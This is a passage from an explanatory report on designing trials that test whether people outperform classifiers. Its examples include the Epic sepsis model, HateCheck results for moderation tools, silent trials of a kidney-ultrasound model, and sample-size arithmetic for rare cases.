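
The model could look better than this because some of its inputs reflected clinicians' judgment. For example, a doctor notices that a patient is confused and clammy, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so its score rises. Some hours later, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every prediction up to that moment credits the model with predicting the sepsis, although the doctor suspected it first. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed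 such an order before the patient met the criteria. If a hospital replaced doctors' judgment with the model's score, those orders would stop, and the model would lose some of the inputs that made it look good.

Losing clinicians' orders doesn't explain the Epic model's whole drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, then, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest from losing the orders.

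An Epic spokesperson replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. Both findings could be true. An alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion might still prompt a busy team to act sooner, but that would not show that the model could identify such patients without the doctor.

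The problem extends beyond sepsis. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges. A charge records that a clinician ordered a test, but not the result. These models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to published results for models using the full electronic record. Much of the fuller models' performance may therefore come from decisions clinicians had already made.

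Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians' orders, so the new version can pick out many patients before anybody orders a test. Its predictions may still depend partly on human judgment, because its inputs include nurses' assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

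An evaluator can run the same checks on any classifier whose inputs record what people did. One is to count only the predictions made before the first sign that a person has noticed the problem. Another is to compare the classifier with one built without the human inputs. A moderation classifier that uses the number of user complaints needs these checks too, because each complaint is a reader's judgment.

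### An evaluation in order

A trial designed to find a human advantage has eight parts:

1. Ask practitioners which facts would change their answer.
2. Write pairs of cases that differ only in one of those facts.
3. Include enough cases of each rare type.
4. Give people the information they have at work.
5. Score the person, the classifier and both together, by type of case.
6. Weight errors by the harm they do.
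7. Run a silent trial, with the classifier working on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide.
8. Fix in advance the result that would stop automation.

The stopping result is chosen last because it depends on the types and weights chosen earlier, but it has to be written down before anyone sees a score.

### Asking practitioners and writing pairs

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, mostly by monitoring and reporting it. They asked what content moderation systems get wrong. Several interviewees said the systems flag people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them. From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 things a classifier should be able to do and wrote tests for 29 of them.

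Eighteen of the tests use hateful texts, and 11 use harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". The table shows the accuracy of Google's Perspective on some of the tests.

| Type of text | Right answer | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open statement of hatred for a group | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
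| Positive statement that names a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Quotation of a hateful remark in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Hateful statement reversed by a negation | Not hateful | 3.8% |

SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, had the opposite problem. It recognised 7.9% of the open statements of hatred and 100% of the positive statements, because it labelled nearly everything harmless. An overall score is a poor guide here, since a classifier that labelled every case hateful would be right 68.8% of the time. Pairs of texts that differ in the decisive fact reveal both problems, because a classifier that ignores that fact gives both texts the same label and gets one wrong.

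Later work has extended the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. Translating tests therefore cannot replace asking local practitioners. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In one of its test sets, the model SeaLLM recognised 78% of open statements of hatred but only 45% of direct threats.

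The weaknesses HateCheck found in 2020 lasted for years. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate, and all missed too much hate that was implied without slurs.

HateCheck can detect when a classifier fails to use context in the text, but not when it is missing context from outside the text, because the decisive fact is always in the text. Röttger and colleagues limited it to single texts whose labels nearly everyone agreed on, and excluded, for instance, humour and anything that depends on the conversation or the speaker. To test for missing context, an evaluator has to keep the words the same and change the thread, the account or the speaker.

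Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested automated systems on a type of case in which the speaker matters. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post and were told to assume that its author also belonged to the community. Overall, the systems' agreement with the majority of judges ranged from slightly below chance to only modestly above it. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

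This does not yet establish a human advantage, because the community members supplied the reference labels and were not scored themselves. The models may also have lacked the supposition about the author, since their basic prompt contained only a definition of the task. An evaluator could remove both doubts by giving both people and models the speaker's identity and scoring each judge against the others, while treating majority votes with caution. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

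Chance and Chang's attempt to fix the problem shows why both halves of a pair matter. When they told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its combined score (F1) for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the instruction also made the model less likely to flag real insults. A test of only reclaimed uses would have missed this second effect.

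### How many rare cases are enough

The 20 context-dependent cases in the example are too few to show reliably whether the person or the classifier is better. If the person is right on 80% of them, the classifier is right on 50%, and their errors are independent, the person alone will be right on about 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 cases and the classifier alone on about 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2. The other ten or so can't show who is better, because both will be right or both will be wrong.

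If the person and the classifier were equally good, each of the ten disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, would be 112/1,024, or about 0.11. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the evaluator would report no significant difference, even though the person is 30 percentage points more accurate. A test on 1,000 random cases would detect this advantage only about 37% of the time.

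With 100 context-dependent cases, the expected split is 40 to 10. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 42,000 tests, and a trial of this size would detect the advantage about 99% of the time. Detecting a smaller advantage takes more cases. If the person is right on 70% and the classifier on 60%, the evaluator needs about 360 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Finding 100 such cases by random sampling would take about 5,000 cases, so writing them or searching for them usually takes less work. If the evaluator writes 50 pairs, the unit of comparison is the pair, because its two cases aren't independent. A classifier that ignores the decisive fact gets one case right in every pair. A person who is right 80% of the time gets both cases right in 64% of pairs and both wrong in 4%, so the person should beat the classifier on about 32 of the 50 pairs and lose to it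 on about 2.

If a test set includes extra rare cases, its results need to be weighted by how often each type of case occurs in practice. In the example, overall accuracy is 0.98 times the accuracy on ordinary cases plus 0.02 times the accuracy on context-dependent ones. The 2% share has to be estimated from a random sample of real cases. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used such samples to score classifiers on representative posts in several languages.

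The rare types should include unusual conditions as well as unusual facts. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that learned to find a surface-to-surface missile from images taken at a slant. When it received images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident, so a rule that sent doubtful images to people would have sent them few of these. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. The account doesn't include people's accuracy on the same images, so it shows a classifier failing after a distribution shift, but not whether people would have done better, or by how much.

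### Giving people a fair test

People's scores are misleading if the trial withholds information they would have at work, such as the patient histories that made radiologists slightly more accurate. Timing also matters, because a model can be early by its own reference label and still be later than the doctors. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use to train their models. But all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey can't show how often these clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

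A trial needs three scores for each type of case: people alone, the classifier alone, and people who can see the classifier's output. The third can't be calculated from the other two. The radiologists' average did not improve when they had help from a classifier more accurate than most of them. Some people will not use the system at all. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help.

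The evaluator then weights each error by its harm. For the new Epic model, Wong and colleagues chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at the University of Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Michigan's staff would check about 6.7 patients needlessly for each one with sepsis, and Oregon's about 2.8. If catching a case early is worth five needless checks, the alerts are worthwhile in Oregon but not in Michigan.

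### Running the classifier silently

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, another of the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the old version's performance also varied across nine hospitals, and was worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A silent trial measures a classifier's performance on the cases, equipment and records of the place that will use it.

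*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict whether a blockage will require surgery. Doctors treated the infants as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions.

| Test | AUROC | Share of blocked kidneys flagged | Share of other kidneys cleared |
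|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, after a change in file preparation | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, with a retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but giving the model this information raised its AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them restored most of its performance. A doctor would probably not have noticed the difference on screen. People can therefore have a large advantage over a model for a reason unrelated to understanding the patient, and engineers can remove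 that advantage within days of finding the cause.

Kwong and colleagues looked for the fault and tested the repair on the same images, so the 0.85 could be too favourable. The second silent trial is better evidence because it used new images. Neither trial measures whether doctors outperform the model, because the reference label was whether the infant eventually had surgery, which the doctors decided. To compare doctors with the model, the team would have had to ask doctors for a prediction at each first scan.

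*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against patients' actual conditions. Labels can also make a classifier look less accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody ever suspected counted as a false alarm.

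A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the output. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore distinguishes silent trials from trials in which researchers show clinicians the output and measure how clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes change.

### Deciding what would stop automation

The organisation should commit to a standard beforehand, because once people have paid for a system, they can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result. Kwong and colleagues set part of such a standard when they aimed to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, since missing one would be particularly harmful. In the first silent trial, the model met this target by flagging everyone, which caught 100% of cases. A useful standard therefore also limits false alarms, or caps the total harm from both kinds of error.

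In the running example, the organisation could write that people will keep the context-dependent cases if, on at least 100 of them, their mistakes do less total harm than the classifier's and the exact test gives a probability below 0.05. If it tests 29 types of case, as HateCheck does, chance will produce one or two such results even if people have no advantage on any of them, so a surprising result needs a second test on new cases. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the classifier is safe. Where errors could kill, the organisation could instead require evidence that the classifier is at most a stated amount worse than people on each type.

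*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, proposes a similar approach for hospitals. A hospital would start with a small pilot and expand the system only if it met standards, set beforehand, for safety, benefit and fit with staff's work. Otherwise, the hospital would revise or stop it.

### What a trial leaves out

Practitioners can only list the facts they think of. Nobody planning the kidney trial would have listed the image format, and a ship's crew might not think to list a broken identification system. Reading the classifier's mistakes helps to find such facts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined the false positives among the top 0.5% of the classifiers' scores to see what had caused the errors. In a silent trial, staff can likewise review every case in which the classifier and a person disagreed and both were confident.

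Opponents adapt to a classifier only after they encounter it, so testing on a fixed set of cases overstates how well it will work against them. An organisation can pay people to try to get past the classifier for several weeks and record how long they take to succeed. This shows how quickly the protection wears off, although real opponents may be more patient or inventive.

People's performance can also change once the system is live. Volunteers in a trial know that someone is scoring them, but a reviewer who has accepted 5,000 correct outputs may stop looking closely at the next one. Patriot officers lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft during years of training that emphasised other things. To detect such declines, an organisation can have staff answer a random sample of live cases before they see the classifier's output. If they are less accurate on the sample than in the trial,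 they have lost skill or attention, or the cases have become harder.

People's responses to a live classifier can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organ damage comes from another illness. The patient may now meet the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, and the alert counts as correct. The four health systems they studied recorded about as much sepsis after introducing the new model as before, so the effect was probably small there.

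A trial that takes a year may end after the model it tested has gone out of use. Google's Perspective, on which many moderation studies relied, is being retired, and Chance and Chang's audit, published in November 2026, tested models that OpenAI and others had already replaced. The cases and human answers are still useful, because an evaluator who has kept them can run a new model on the same cases in a day.

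### What hospitals must do now, and when to retest

US hospitals can buy a classifier that has never had a trial like this. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the Epic model on their own patients, but note that many install such tools without this testing.

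Hospitals that run a silent trial as research must meet more formal requirements. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a US ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device and must require checks for bias across groups of patients. The researchers must also document how the system handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before they move beyond silent testing.

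No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced CANAIRI, a project to promote local testing. The project is now writing guidance. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden says the group would like silent trials to become mandatory. In content moderation, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators, but only for systems already in use. The US Air Force is under pressure to move faster, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* (2026) calls for a shift from deliberate experimentation to using AI throughout the service.

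There is little evidence on how often to retest. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few studies of how organisations monitor, update or retire models in routine practice. Still, any change to the model, its instructions, its alert threshold or the format of its inputs can invalidate earlier results, so the organisation should rerun the stored cases before the change goes live and compare the results for each type of case.

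Changes in the outside world come without such warning, so the organisation also needs to check live cases regularly. The sample-size calculation gives a rough interval between checks. A department that decides 20,000 cases a year, 2% of them context-dependent, sees about 100 context-dependent cases every three months, which is enough to detect a large change. A department that decides 2,000 cases a year would need two and a half years to see that many, so it has to rely on written pairs or share results with similar departments. Where opponents are active, as in spam filtering or air defence, three months may be too long, and the organisation should test at once if overrides or appeals rise suddenly.

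The test cases need replacing too. If engineers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes the same pairs, its score on them stops predicting its score on new ones. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping some pairs secret and by asking practitioners every year what the classifier has been getting wrong.
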